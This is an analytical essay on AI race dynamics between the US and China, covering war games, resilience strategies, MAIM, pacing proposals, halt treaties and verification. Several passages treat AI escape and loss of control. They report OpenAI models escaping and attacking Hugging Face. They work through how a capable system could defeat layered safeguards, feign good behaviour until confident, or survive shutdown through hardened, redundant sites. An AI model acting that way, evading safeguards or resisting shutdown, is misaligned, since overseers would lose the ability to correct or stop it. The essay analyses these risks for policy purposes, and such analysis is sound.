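Exercises can show how people behave when they are not given payoffs. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams represent states and two represent technology companies, usually with two or three players each. In each turn, the teams choose policies and how to divide their AI research, without knowing what the others will do in that turn. They can also keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

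The teams often raced. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but frequently gave it low priority in private. They tended to side with their own governments. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

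Players found it hard to cooperate and often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down and work on safety. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators became more worried about war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the independence of Western states. In the models' terms, such an agreement raises the loser's payoff.

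These patterns, particularly the attacks by losing teams, resemble what the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence of what states would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and wrote up their own impressions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and five games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on that risk. The game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophe, and the later rules included ways for everyone to lose together, so players who concluded that racing was dangerous did so partly because of the rules.

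The attempts at cooperation are somewhat better evidence, because players who worried about AI and knew about the shared danger still struggled to trust each other during an afternoon of play. Governments with real secrets and armies may well find it harder.

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise is useful for seeing which beliefs matter. Participants respond to a Chinese crash programme and then to an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large advantage wanted to act more aggressively and bypass the government's usual procedures, and they took steps that could do more to unsettle relations with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently.

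The participants were in effect arguing about A, B and c. The company's claim did not settle the matter, because they first had to judge whether it was true and whether the advantage would last. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. This suggests that better technical evidence could resolve part of the disagreement about the prize. It would do less to resolve the disagreement between participants who feared falling behind China and those who feared for humanity, because the two groups were also weighing different harms.

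Two Moonshots belongs to a series that also includes Robot Insurgency. Rich Girven, who described the series for RAND, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players per run. He wrote that the aim was "not prediction but preparedness". Six runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often American officials would choose to race. All the participants in Two Moonshots played advisers to an American president. Some recommended seeking an understanding with Beijing, but no team played China, so no one could accept or refuse it.

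## Stability through resilience instead of threats

In most models of the race, a country races or threatens partly because it fears the consequences of coming second. In 2026 several RAND researchers proposed reducing that fear by making the United States harder to hurt. A country that could absorb a rival's breakthrough, an attack on its data centres or an accident with its own AI would have less reason to start a war over any of them.

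### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, who had criticised MAIM in 2025 with Rehman and Mueller, calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

1. Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to design a disease.
2. Intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI in China and elsewhere, and get better at spotting misuse, detecting loss of control and tracing attacks. Mazarr expects this to matter more than intelligence on foreign armies.
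3. Investment. The United States would spend enough on building and using AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. Resilience. The country would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could knock it out in one blow. It would also protect power and water systems, train the public, and practise running essential services while they are damaged.

Resilience is central because, as Mazarr admits, the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. If American computing were spread over so many protected sites that no strike could stop it, Washington would not need much faith in a Chinese promise not to strike.

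An American promise would be hard to reconcile with other advice Washington is getting. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that officials simulate a crisis to work out when they would act to block a Chinese AGI programme, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds. Governments often rehearse wars they hope to avoid, but a Chinese planner who heard about the exercise would probably trust the promise less. The mutual sabotage in Root's model also suggests that a shared interest in peace may not be enough to sustain a promise.

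The proposal depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields. He thinks so many causes interact in biology and strategic decision-making that even enormous intelligence will not bring proportionate results. Scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories still have to make things, which takes years. He also thinks superintelligence will need approaches beyond today's language models, which makes uneven progress more likely. If he is right, no government will suddenly find that a rival can dictate terms to it, and there will be no particular moment when an attack would make sense.

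He instead expects a long series of separate dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an agent that damages a power grid. The attack on Hugging Face is a mild example. It gave no country an advantage over another, and a Chinese threat to sabotage American data centres would have done little to prevent it, because OpenAI was running a test and did not expect its models to escape.

### Shooting the rapids

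Mueller later wrote the AGI Rideout strategy with David Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst. In a podcast interview, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the path to AGI to shooting rapids. A crew in rapids moves at the speed of the water and has to keep the boat upright, unlike a regatta crew, which can choose how hard to row. They argue that governments are like the crew in rapids because they have limited influence over how fast AI advances and cannot see far ahead. The strategy therefore does not aim to win the race or slow it.

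The name comes from nuclear planning. A country that could ride out an attack did not have to launch its missiles at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller have in mind the longer transition from the 1950s, when Americans worried that a surprise attack might disarm them, to the late 1960s, when both superpowers had forces that would survive one. Those forces gave leaders more options in a crisis and more time to choose. Frelinger calls time an asset because a leader who expects to be able to handle tomorrow's problem does not have to gamble everything today.

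To get the same effect with AI, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains little by attacking it. They also want the country to develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as rivals introduce them.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of Rideout, the strategy would set up one agency to speed up those countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch foreign AI. The review objects that Rideout's proponents reject MAIM partly because nobody can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on the new centre to spot dangerous military uses in time. The two tasks are similar, but a mistake would do much less harm under Rideout. A false report that China has a new kind of drone swarm would lead the United States to waste money on a defence it doesn't need, while under MAIM a false report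 that China is about to reach superintelligence could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. The review's more serious objection, which also applies to Mazarr's proposal, is that recursive self-improvement might be too fast to ride out.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson tries to persuade people who mainly want to win. He starts from *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow's study of high-risk technologies. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads before anybody can respond. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost about $13 billion. AI agents act quickly inside systems like these, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become a regular expense.

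If so, the country that gains most from AI will be the one with the largest benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. The race to reach advanced AI first is then the short opening stage of a longer competition. In Jackson's example, the country that gets there second has costs 5 per cent lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it.

How long that takes depends on the size of the costs. In the invented figures below, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up gets AI two years after the winner.

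| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 4 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | It is ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience is decisive if accidents wipe out nearly all the benefits of AI, but hardly matters if AI mostly works well. Jackson likewise says that resilience matters more as the risks get worse. A government that expects few accidents could accept his whole argument and still put most of its money into the sprint.

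The runner-up in his example also gets the same benefits as the winner once it has the technology. That would be false if the winner used its head start to improve its AI faster and faster. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme outcomes, including human extinction, though he says they could happen. In a note, he also sets aside the possibility that the losers would sabotage the winner, which MAIM focuses on.

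His practical proposals are useful even to someone who doubts the economics. Companies could limit how fast an AI agent may act and which systems it can enter. Power companies could keep a way to run the grid without AI. Most such measures work regardless of what caused the trouble. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand can do so before anyone knows the cause. In the Robot Insurgency exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, by contrast, officials could not decide what to do until they knew whether they faced China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

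### If the change comes suddenly

Mazarr concedes that his conclusions could change if "a single, profound threshold" appeared on the way to superintelligence. An intelligence recursion is the obvious candidate for such a threshold.

Suppose power companies and armed forces need a year to find and repair the weaknesses that a new generation of AI can exploit. If a new generation arrives every two years, these organizations are exposed half the time. If recursive self-improvement produces one every month, 12 more will have arrived by the time they are ready for the first. Spending more on resilience would speed up repairs, but probably not to a month, because engineers have to replace equipment and people have to learn new routines.

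Mazarr describes AI progress as gradual and uneven, and METR's evidence supports that part of his premise, because AI sped up research at Anthropic before it could do all of it. But gradual progress can still be fast, and METR's best estimate is that the company's pace had doubled in a year.

Uneven progress could also cause sudden change. Mazarr's examples of slow fields mostly involve living things, factories or human decisions. AI research happens largely on computers, where experiments usually give results much sooner than drug trials, so it could be one of the first fields in which AI pulls far ahead. Progress there would speed up progress elsewhere. Mazarr's essay does not consider this possibility, and it is the main reason to doubt that uneven progress will be calm.

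Some of Mazarr's argument would hold even if recursive self-improvement were fast. A superintelligence would still need time to build the interceptors and drones with which Aschenbrenner expects it to disarm a nuclear power. The victim might have a year or two to respond, except against cyberattacks. However, a system that escaped its owners' control could start spreading with only a network and some computers to run on. The time needed for manufacturing therefore protects better against conquest than against loss of control. This distinction is inferred from Mazarr's premise, and he does not argue it himself.

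Mazarr acknowledges that governments' beliefs also matter. He sees little sign that either government expects imminent defeat, and says that most Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual, with the spread of AI through the economy mattering as much as having the best model. If either government changed its mind, a promise not to attack would be harder to sustain. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a different promise, to hold back in developing AI, becomes harder to enforce as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. A promise not to sabotage would probably weaken for the same reason, at the time when a frightened government would be most tempted to break it.

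Matt Chessen, another RAND researcher, treats uncertainty as the problem. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), he describes seven typical strategies, including deterrence, acceleration and a moratorium. He argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions, so he wants the United States to keep its options open. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 473*, lists the steps this would involve, including better tools for seeing what frontier AI can do, help for society to cope with disruption, and emergency plans. These steps would be useful whether superintelligence arrived slowly or suddenly. But some options exclude each other. For example, a government that has moved its data centres into bunkers cannot easily offer to leave them open to attack.

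### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

MAIM works only if states can disable each other's AI projects, so those projects must remain open to attack. Mazarr wants to make such attacks impossible. If both countries followed his advice, neither could enforce MAIM.

The shared word "resilience" can hide the disagreement between Mazarr and MAIM. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, also recommends resilience, but in the supply chains for military technology and computing power. For AI projects themselves, it says that a credible threat of offence is probably the best defence. Mazarr's advice implies that the United States should put its most advanced AI project in a bunker, but MAIM implies that it should not.

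The two sides also disagree about how easy sabotage is today. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is fairly easy, so they say MAIM already describes the position states are in. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because a state might be able to ruin one important training run with a cyberattack but be unable to stop a whole industry.

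Mazarr's main theoretical objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. The superpowers relied on their ability to strike second, whereas under MAIM states would prepare to strike first. This is an accurate description of the two systems.

The best defense of MAIM is that nuclear deterrence also required each side to leave something exposed. Protecting missiles guaranteed retaliation, but a country that protected its cities might feel free to attack. This was the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the model for MAIM's proposal to leave AI projects vulnerable.

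The dispute then depends on whether AI could let its owner escape nuclear retaliation. If it never will, as James Fearon argues, hardening a data centre makes both countries calmer, as protecting a missile in a silo does. If a recursion could let its owner disarm everyone else, hardening a data centre lets a country pursue that advantage in safety. Mazarr's argument and the case for MAIM may therefore share a view of what made the Cold War stable and differ over what superintelligence can do. If so, better evidence about the speed and military effects of a recursion could resolve much of the disagreement.

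Even if hardening would make the world more stable, the transition could be dangerous. New bunkers take time to build, and a rival that relies on sabotage can watch the construction. It might attack before they were finished, for the same reason that a nuclear power might attack before its enemy completed a missile shield. The superpowers went through the Berlin and Cuban crises before they reached the safer position that Frelinger and Mueller want to imitate. Promises of restraint would be most valuable during the transition, when neither country could yet rely on its defences.

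Some alignment researchers want AI computers to remain vulnerable to attack too. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), the scenario from Kokotajlo's group, has the world deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The group's plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no country could build a decisive lead behind its defences. Mazarr likewise wants to prevent a decisive lead, but he would protect the computers from attack.

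### Accidents and adversaries

Resilience helps against misuse and limited accidents. Better defences might have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face, and an agent with narrow permissions can do less damage when it goes wrong. Companies have plenty of room to improve. Jackson cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies adopting AI said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

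A misaligned system might search for gaps in a company's defences, which an accident can't do. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards, and each would miss a random fault one time in ten. A random fault would get past all three one time in a thousand. Now suppose a very capable system is trying to escape, can study each safeguard, and has a 90 per cent chance of getting past each one. It would get past all three about 73 per cent of the time. An official who had seen the same safeguards stop hundreds of accidents could easily overestimate how well they would work against such a system.

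A clever enough system that wanted to escape could also behave well until it was confident of winning. Jackson's approach is attractive partly because frequent small accidents give people practice and show them what to repair, but a system that waited would give them no such practice.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Recovery requires that someone can still stop or repair the cause of the shock. If humans have lost control of an AI, they may be able to keep water running for a while, but that time is much less valuable without a way to regain control and end the emergency. Resilience therefore addresses the alignment concern only while AI is too weak to defeat the defences. Once AI can defeat them, safety depends on its goals.

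Mazarr's resilience programme lists critical infrastructure first and "a broad-based approach to AI alignment and control" last. For an alignment researcher, the last item is most of the problem. Mazarr does not explain what the United States should do if its next system is ready before the methods for controlling it are. His call to keep investing suggests that it should continue, at least while China does. Frelinger and Mueller do not want to restrict the pace of development either, though Mueller says they deal mainly with geopolitics and that AI raises other concerns.

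### Switching off a hardened system

Protecting AI infrastructure from a foreign attack could also make it harder for its owner to shut down. Mazarr does not discuss this possibility. The effects in the table are inferences from the measures he recommends.

| Measure | If a rival attacks | If the owner wants to shut the system down |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, guards and air defences | Less damage | Little effect, as long as staff can get in |
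| Hidden sites | The rival may not find them | Emergency crews may not find them either |
| Backups that take over automatically | Work continues elsewhere | Work may continue elsewhere after one site goes off |
| AI that defends the network | It blocks intruders | It might block its owner if it were misaligned |

A strong building need not stop an owner from shutting down its own system, because the owner has keys and passwords that an attacker lacks. Backups are a bigger problem, because a network designed to survive the loss of any site will also keep running when its owner switches one off. Hardening could also remove a last resort. In Robot Insurgency, participants considered using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the rogue agents, but these would achieve little against data centres shielded from a Chinese strike. Under MAIM, China's ability to destroy an American project would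 provide a crude second way to stop it if the Americans lost control. Full hardening would remove that option and leave only the shutdown controls the owner had built.

Jackson shows that a shutdown could be hard even without bunkers. Many customers share a data centre, so emergency responders might not work out in time which system to stop. He recommends ways to shut down one customer's AI without closing the whole site, and kill switches for individual agents. He also wants state and local officials to check in advance whether they have the legal power to act. With these measures, a network hardened against bombing might still be easy for its owner to shut down.

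A single command that could stop every site would attract foreign hackers, and a misaligned AI system would have strong reason to disable it. Manual switches at each site would be harder to hack but slower and less certain to work. If each site independently had a 98 per cent chance of carrying out an order in time, four sites would all stop about 92 per cent of the time, but 40 sites only about 45 per cent. One site left running might be enough for the system to copy itself elsewhere. A defence planner would want 40 sites because a rival whose strikes were just as reliable would also have only about a 45 per cent chance of stopping them all.

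## Pacing, verification and talks between rivals

Resilience measures do not change the speed of AI development. In the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking governments for the means to change that speed. Pacing would mainly slow the use of AI to build stronger AI. It is meant to give alignment researchers more time and to assure security analysts that the United States will stay ahead of China.

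### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* called for tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. A day after its publication, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives.

OpenAI's support for the letter was similarly conditional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a company statement that the world will need to pace AI if its development accelerates too much "at some point in the future". A company can endorse that without slowing down today, and it has a commercial reason not to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

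Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. Amodei mainly wants time for alignment research. The two could agree on a six-month delay and still disagree about whether it had worked, because Altman would judge it by whether power companies and hospitals had repaired their systems, and Amodei by whether anyone understood the new models better.

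In September a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties would check that they kept to it. The letter also supported laws and international action, but predicted that AI would move faster than either.

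### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explains why he now favours slowing down, though he saw little point in it in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive anybody or act on their own, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend it on alignment.

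His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives an outside team lasting access much like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
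3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by November. In *Part 2*, published that month, Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

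These proposals would apply earlier in development than Anthropic's policy of June 2026, in which the company asked for government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. A developer may use a model only for internal research and never release it, so a rule about deployment could miss an intelligence recursion.

Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger". If the wait applied only to jumps of 20 points or more on some test, a company could avoid it by making two jumps of 12. Delaney expects the same tactic, salami slicing, from a state trying not to provoke its rival. Lawmakers could prevent companies from doing this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait.

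### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would buy

A company can keep doing research with its older models during the wait, so it loses less than 60 to 90 days of progress with each wait. The table uses invented research speeds. It assumes a wait of 75 days, a rival that does not wait, and a lead of 90 days, roughly the gap Raschka found between the best public American and Chinese models.

| Research speed during the wait, compared with using the new model | Lead lost in each wait | Waits before the lead is gone |
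|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75 days | 1 |
| Half | About 38 days | 2 |
| Two-thirds | 25 days | 3 |
| Nine-tenths | About 8 days | 12 |

When a company waits, it delays dangerous capabilities by as many days as it loses from its lead, so a wait that barely reduces the lead does little to slow AI. At two-thirds speed, each wait delays those capabilities by 25 days, and Amodei's extra year would take about 15 waits.

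The main benefit would therefore have to come from studying the new model before it starts work on its successor. Alignment researchers would have two or three months to examine their company's strongest system, and could catch a flaw before any later system inherited it, rather than three generations later.

But a wait makes AI safer only if researchers know how to use it. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, about as long as one wait, and still could not determine precisely how much the company had sped up. A hidden goal is probably harder to find than a change of speed. If alignment takes the decade that Kokotajlo's group wants, a series of short waits will not give researchers enough time.

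Amodei responds to fears of losing the American lead by proposing that companies coordinate. If every company waits, none loses ground to the others, and he writes that a coordinated strategy would gain time without giving up that lead. This works among American companies under one law, but it works against China only if China also waits or export controls slow Chinese laboratories by about as much as waiting slows American ones.

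### The argument about China

Amodei's position on China comes to five claims:

1. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
2. A pause by the democracies would let them do so, and is neither feasible nor desirable.
3. The United States is ahead and can use export controls on chips to stay ahead, which leaves it some room to slow down.
4. China has its own reasons to fear a loss of control, so it may accept some limits. (This is implicit in any proposal to coordinate with Beijing.)
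5. Limits are worth little unless each side can check that the other is keeping to them.

Bauschard objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei seeks. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while treating it as a tool of whichever country leads.

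Amodei could reply that nobody has demonstrated a catastrophic loss of control either, and that governments have to prepare for dangers before they have proof. This is reasonable, but it means the size of each danger matters. Delaying a year to reduce the risk of losing control is worthwhile if a Chinese lead would only mean that the United States loses some exports and influence, but even a month may be too long if it would put the United States at China's mercy. The alleged contradiction between fearing a rival's AI and fearing one's own is less serious, because AI might serve its owner well for several years and then escape control.

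Hawks think Amodei concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump's view that the important thing is to win. Trump said in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that it would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the United States could accept many of the delays Amodei proposes and still be ahead, but Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going and share nothing.

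Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The controls don't rule out an agreement, since Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties while Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But those treaties limited both sides' weapons, whereas under Amodei's plan the United States would ask China to slow its AI while trying to keep it behind.

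### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means companies have shaped the rules to suit themselves, usually by making it harder for others to compete. Anthropic already writes risk reports and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer.

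Chinese state media made much the same complaint. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China Daily described the September calls from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The newspaper compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The wait itself does not fit the charge well. It would most constrain the company with the strongest model, while a company far behind the frontier would have nothing to wait for. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state AI rules. Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum. An industry trying to escape regulation would more likely ask for one weak federal law to replace separate state laws.

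The charge is stronger when it comes to who designs the tests. If Anthropic's staff know more than any official about what a dangerous model looks like, the government's threshold may end up resembling Anthropic's. Congress could reduce this problem by giving a public body its own experts and exempting small developers. The danger Amodei describes could be real even if his motives were entirely commercial.

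### The complaint that pacing is too weak

Mowshowitz criticizes the plan on alignment grounds. He thinks Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small, and he complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that Anthropic's standards will be anywhere near good enough for superintelligence.

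Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices spread because talented people prefer to work there. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. This works best for the leading company, which is a reason to lead, but Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz points out that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a note, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

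The British government's AI Security Institute has given the pessimists some support. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Amodei could accept this and say that this is why researchers need more time. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and his critics would be closer to resolving their disagreement if they decided in advance which findings should make Anthropic stop.

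### MIRI's halt

Researchers at MIRI want governments to stop before they have such findings. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go on without risking extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. People could keep using today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and because neither trusts the other, much of it concerns verification:

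- Nobody may train a model with more than about 10^24 calculations, which is well below what frontier models use. Inspectors monitor somewhat smaller training runs.
- Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to be in a place that inspectors can monitor.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the agreement harder to verify, becomes illegal. Otherwise somebody could find a way to train a dangerous model below the limit.

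The website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft has the parties presume that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without the supervising agency's permission is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors then need to show only that the developer broke the limits, whatever its motives.

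One practical argument for a halt over pacing is that a halt could be easier to verify, even though it demands a much greater sacrifice. To enforce a ceiling on training under a halt, inspectors need to know how many calculations a training run used. Pacing requires them to know how fast a laboratory is improving its AI, which METR could not measure precisely even with Anthropic's help.

The advantage is smaller than it first appears, because many data centres would stay open to run today's AI models. Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips in them were serving customers or training new models. The ban on research would be even harder to check.

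Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A halt currently lacks political support, but his objection that authoritarian states would get AI first applies mainly to a pause by democracies alone. It applies to MIRI's plan only if China could cheat undetected.

### What inspectors would have to find out

MAIM, pacing and a halt all require each side to learn more about the other's laboratories than it could by counting chips.

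| | What a state must know about its rival | What a count of chips would miss |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Whether it has begun a recursion or another bid for dominance | A recursion inside an ordinary commercial data centre |
| Pacing | Whether a much stronger model has started building its successor too soon | Almost everything, since the same chips can serve customers or do research |
| A halt | Whether anyone is training above the ceiling or hiding chips | Research that makes small training runs more powerful |

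If states cannot verify what their rivals are doing, MAIM may lead to an attack based on a guess, and each country may abandon pacing because it suspects the other of hurrying. Under a halt, a country that cheats could end up with the only superintelligence.

Chips are still a good place to start. They come from a small number of factories, which can record every sale, and large clusters of them need a lot of electricity. But sales records are incomplete, and American investigators are looking into possible smuggling of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Inspectors can also know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. The November restrictions covered remote access because Chinese companies could rent computing power in data centres abroad. And if China eventually makes most of its own chips, tracking them will require its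 cooperation.

Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre to find out what chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could later pick some snapshots and ask the developer to prove which run had produced them.

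Random checks of this kind are much better at catching big violations than small ones. If inspectors examine 300 snapshots and 1 per cent of all snapshots come from a forbidden training run, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. If a small research team produces one snapshot in 10,000, the chance is about 3 per cent. MIRI's ceiling on large training runs is therefore easier to enforce than its ban on research.

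Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei wants, can notice things that chips don't record. They can ask engineers why a model suddenly improved, or see that a team has stopped reviewing the AI's work. But Beijing might not believe an American evaluator's report on an American company. Beijing would find Chinese evaluators more convincing, but Washington would suspect them of spying.

Chinese companies often let anyone download their models, so foreign researchers can test them directly and verify their abilities more easily. But a wait before using a model for research makes no sense once anyone can download it. Inspectors would have to check models before release, when access is most sensitive.

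### Why inspection can expose secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state will sign an arms agreement only if inspections reveal enough to show whether its rival is cheating, but not so much that they make its own forces easier to attack. Often no inspection meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors searching for banned weapons could also learn things that would help an enemy attack the government.

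An invented example shows how a deal can fail even if both sides want it. Suppose inspectors must see at least 60 per cent of a laboratory's records to have a good chance of detecting banned recursive self-improvement, but the laboratory's government thinks a rival who saw more than 40 per cent could copy the laboratory's methods. No level of access would satisfy both sides. If better tools let inspectors achieve the same chance of detection with 30 per cent of the records, both sides could accept any level between 30 and 40 per cent.

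Inspections can give away more technical knowledge about AI than about most weapons. An inspector who reads a laboratory's research records may learn how to build its next model, whereas counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build them. The laboratory cannot take the knowledge back if the agreement collapses. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it similarly feared helping competitors.

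Under MAIM, information shared for verification can also make an attack more likely. A data centre plan that helps inspectors would also help a saboteur choose what to hit. An inspection might also reveal that one country is much further ahead than its rival had thought, which would give the rival a reason to attack.

Tools that answer only yes or no would ease the problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could do this. In Shavit's scheme, a chip could store a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, which would let inspectors check the snapshot without possessing the model. But both governments would have to trust the equipment. A Chinese official may suspect that a monitoring program on an American chip also sends information to Washington or could shut the chip down, while an American official would worry that China had altered the program to hide a training run. Engineers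 from both countries would probably have to design and examine the equipment together, which could take years.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, which is much less demanding than inspections. In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed before the summit for the channel, through which each government would notify the other of AI threats. The announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what the governments would tell each other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

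By 11 November, Bessent had given a little more detail about the plans, saying the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing AI and setting up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A hotline between rival governments could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from a Californian laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, a call within the hour might persuade Beijing that the United States was not attacking it. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted such a channel. But a government that had launched an attack could make the same call and blame a rogue AI, so the caller would need to offer evidence. The developer would also have to notice the escape and report it promptly, and OpenAI took about two months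 to disclose its first escapes.

A hotline for reporting accidents does not require either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on it. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards coordination. It could help if it gets officials used to exchanging technical facts.

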